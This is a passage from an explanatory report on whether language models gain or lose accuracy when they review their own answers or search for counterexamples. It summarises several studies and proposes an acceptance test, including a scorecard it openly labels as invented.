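Developers have good reason to be careful about applying any of these savings to attempted disproof. Long and colleagues call a recheck unnecessary if it finds no error, so by their definition a serious search for a counterexample to a true statement is waste. Like Liu and colleagues, they also measured accuracy mainly on ordinary mathematics problems, which all have answers. A developer who relied on this evidence to suppress checks could make a model worse at refuting false theorems without seeing any change in its score on those problems.

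### When review turns right answers wrong

A second look can also make an answer worse, but some studies can't detect this. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested whether eight models could write trick questions that have a tempting wrong answer and don't copy published ones. The models then learned which questions had failed, wrote themselves advice, and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen, because the models kept every question that had passed the first time.

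The gain is also roughly what retrying alone would produce. If each replacement had the same 23% chance of being valid as the original, the valid share would rise to about 41%. In 81% of failures, the replacement had the same kind of fault as the original. The models tested were from 2025, and the language models that judged the questions agreed only moderately with human raters.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted changes in both directions. Zhang asked 29 open-weight models to review their answers without any new information. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. If a model starts with accuracy a, then

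change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

This is the calculation for the 1,000 claims again, with wrong answers in place of false claims. Two of Zhang's results show how much the starting point matters:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before review | 17% | 89% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
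| Wrong answers corrected | 381 | 122 |
| Right answers spoiled | 44 | 159 |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model was much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, but it started with so many right answers that review lowered its accuracy. At the smaller model's rates of correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones, review would stop helping once initial accuracy reached about 65%. Across all models and tasks, always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 cases. On the reading questions, telling models more forcefully to change their answers increased spoiled answers more than corrected ones. Jin and Chen similarly found that models misjudged more programs when asked to explain their verdicts and propose corrections.

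Zhang also tried a classifier that uses the first answer, including the model's confidence in it, to decide whether to ask for a review. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% with no review, 72.3% with review every time, and 86.0% with the classifier. But on a causal reasoning task, review raised another model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while accuracy with the classifier stayed at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, because the surviving records don't establish that every classifier was tested on fresh examples.

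#### Newer models

Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, tested thirteen recent models on a task closer to attempted disproof. Each model has to choose the fastest of four designs for a system that runs language models, using a simulator that recommends one of them but contains a flaw planted by the researchers. Each flaw appears in two problems with the same designs and recommendation but different workloads. In one problem the flaw changes the predictions but the recommended design is still the best, and in the other a different design is better. The model therefore has to notice the flaw and work out whether it makes the recommendation wrong.

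GPT-6 Astra solved both problems in 79 of 87 attempts at a pair, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 65. Every other model solved both in fewer than half of its attempts. In about a quarter of the answers that identified the flaw, the model still chose the wrong design, and even the two best models sometimes abandoned a correct recommendation.

Hwang and colleagues then asked each model to review its choice. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 new errors, a net gain of 12 percentage points over 174 choices. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new errors, a net gain of one point. Review can therefore help one recent model much more than another. However, the models could also read files they had skipped the first time, and the researchers did not compare review with a second independent attempt, so the gains may not come from reconsidering the first answer.

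#### Losing the answer partway through

A model can also reach a right answer and then abandon it before it finishes reasoning. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces off after each line and made the model answer immediately. On the AIME 2025 competition, Qwen3's final answer was right 58.3% of the time, but the model gave the right answer at some point in 91.7% of its traces. This suggests that it abandoned the right answer on a third of the problems.

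That figure probably exaggerates the damage. The traces averaged more than 370 lines, so a model that wavered between two answers had many chances to land on the right one at some point. To account for this, Nguyen and colleagues generated eight answers at each of several random stopping points and estimated how much of the decline exceeded chance. The excess averaged 1.2 percentage points, much less than one third, and reached 3.6 for one model on factual questions.

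Stopping early doesn't reliably keep a model from abandoning a right answer. In a test on questions with images, Caldarella and colleagues stopped a model once its answer had stayed the same for two steps. This cut the average trace from 17.2 lines to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%, and the share of questions on which the model lost a right answer rose from 10.1% to 14.1%.

### An acceptance test for a trained model

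A developer who has trained a model to attempt disproof needs a test that measures both the benefits and these costs. The prompts should ask for ordinary work, such as a proof, a program or a recommendation, and never mention checking. True and false claims should come in matched pairs, like the problems in *SIRIS*, so that a model that accepts every claim or rejects every claim gets exactly half the verdicts right.

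Testing with equal numbers of true and false claims also gives more precise results than testing with a realistic mixture. If only 100 of 1,000 test claims are false, a measured catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, compared with about four if 500 are false. If the model sees each claim in a separate conversation, the developer can measure the two error rates on the balanced set and apply them to the share of false claims expected in use.

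Some of the test claims should come from domains absent from training, and some should be false in ways that training didn't cover. A model trained on algebra problems with missing assumptions could be tested on database queries, or on problems whose flaws arose by accident. The developer should also repeat the training with several random seeds, because a single run can be misleading, as one of the four runs by Zouak and colleagues would have been on its own.

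Higher scores can also come from learning the answer format. One control is to train a second copy of the model on the same claims, with the same layout and amount of text, but replace the searches for counterexamples with routine recalculation. If this copy improves just as much, the searches were not responsible. Missing and unreadable answers should be counted separately. In Zhang's study, OLMo-3-7B appeared to do no harm because it changed none of its answers, but a third of its reviews gave no clear decision, and the scoring rule treated those as decisions to keep the answer.

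The comparison should also include two versions of the untrained model, one instructed to check each claim first and one given as many tokens as the trained model uses. If either does as well as the trained model, the training wasn't needed.

| Measure | How to score it | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at disproof | Share of claims for which the model tries a specific case or consequence before accepting | Counting words such as "wait", which often introduce a confirmation |
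| Tests that could have failed | Share of attempts that detect an error planted in the claim or program | Planting only obvious errors |
| Errors caught | Share of false claims refuted | Giving credit for a right verdict with an invalid counterexample |
| False refutations | Share of true claims refuted | Using only easy true claims |
| Revision | Share of claims dropped after a valid counterexample, and after an invalid one | Reporting only the first figure, which rewards giving in to any objection |
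| Tokens | Average per claim, including searches that find nothing | Leaving out the tokens used by tools or judges |

### A scorecard with invented figures

The figures below are invented. They apply a model's measured rates to 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. The last column gives results for the same trained model when a program checks its counterexamples.

| Measure (all figures invented) | Before training | After training | After training, with a checker |
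|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at disproof | 35% | 85% | 85% |
| Tests that could have failed | 70% | 45% | 45% |
| False claims caught, out of 100 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| True claims refuted, out of 900 | 9 | 90 | 2 |
| Claims dropped after a valid counterexample | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Claims dropped after an invalid counterexample | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Tokens per claim | 2,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| **Refutations that are right** | 77% | 40% | 96% |
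| **Right verdicts, out of 1,000** | 921 | 870 | 948 |

After training, the model gave 51 fewer right verdicts and used two and a half times as many tokens. Accepting every claim without reading it would have given 900 right verdicts. The trained model caught twice as many errors, which a developer might report as a success, but it also refuted 81 more true claims. The second row suggests part of the reason, since the model attempted far more tests but more of them were empty.

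The same model could be worth using elsewhere. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the amount of computation doesn't matter, it does better than the untrained model wherever more than 23% of the claims are false.

Accuracy can mislead too, because a check that never finds an error scores well when most claims are true. *LUCID* (2026) had a language model judge whether steps of reasoning were sound. One round of self-correction cut the model's false alarms from 144 to 76 over 1,000 steps without reducing the share of unsound steps it caught. Several alternatives designed to maximise accuracy caught no unsound steps.

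With the checker, the invented model gives 27 more right verdicts than it did before training and uses 3 million more tokens, which is about 111,000 tokens per extra right verdict. The developer can compare that with the harm a wrong verdict would do. The developer should set limits on false refutations and token use before seeing the results.
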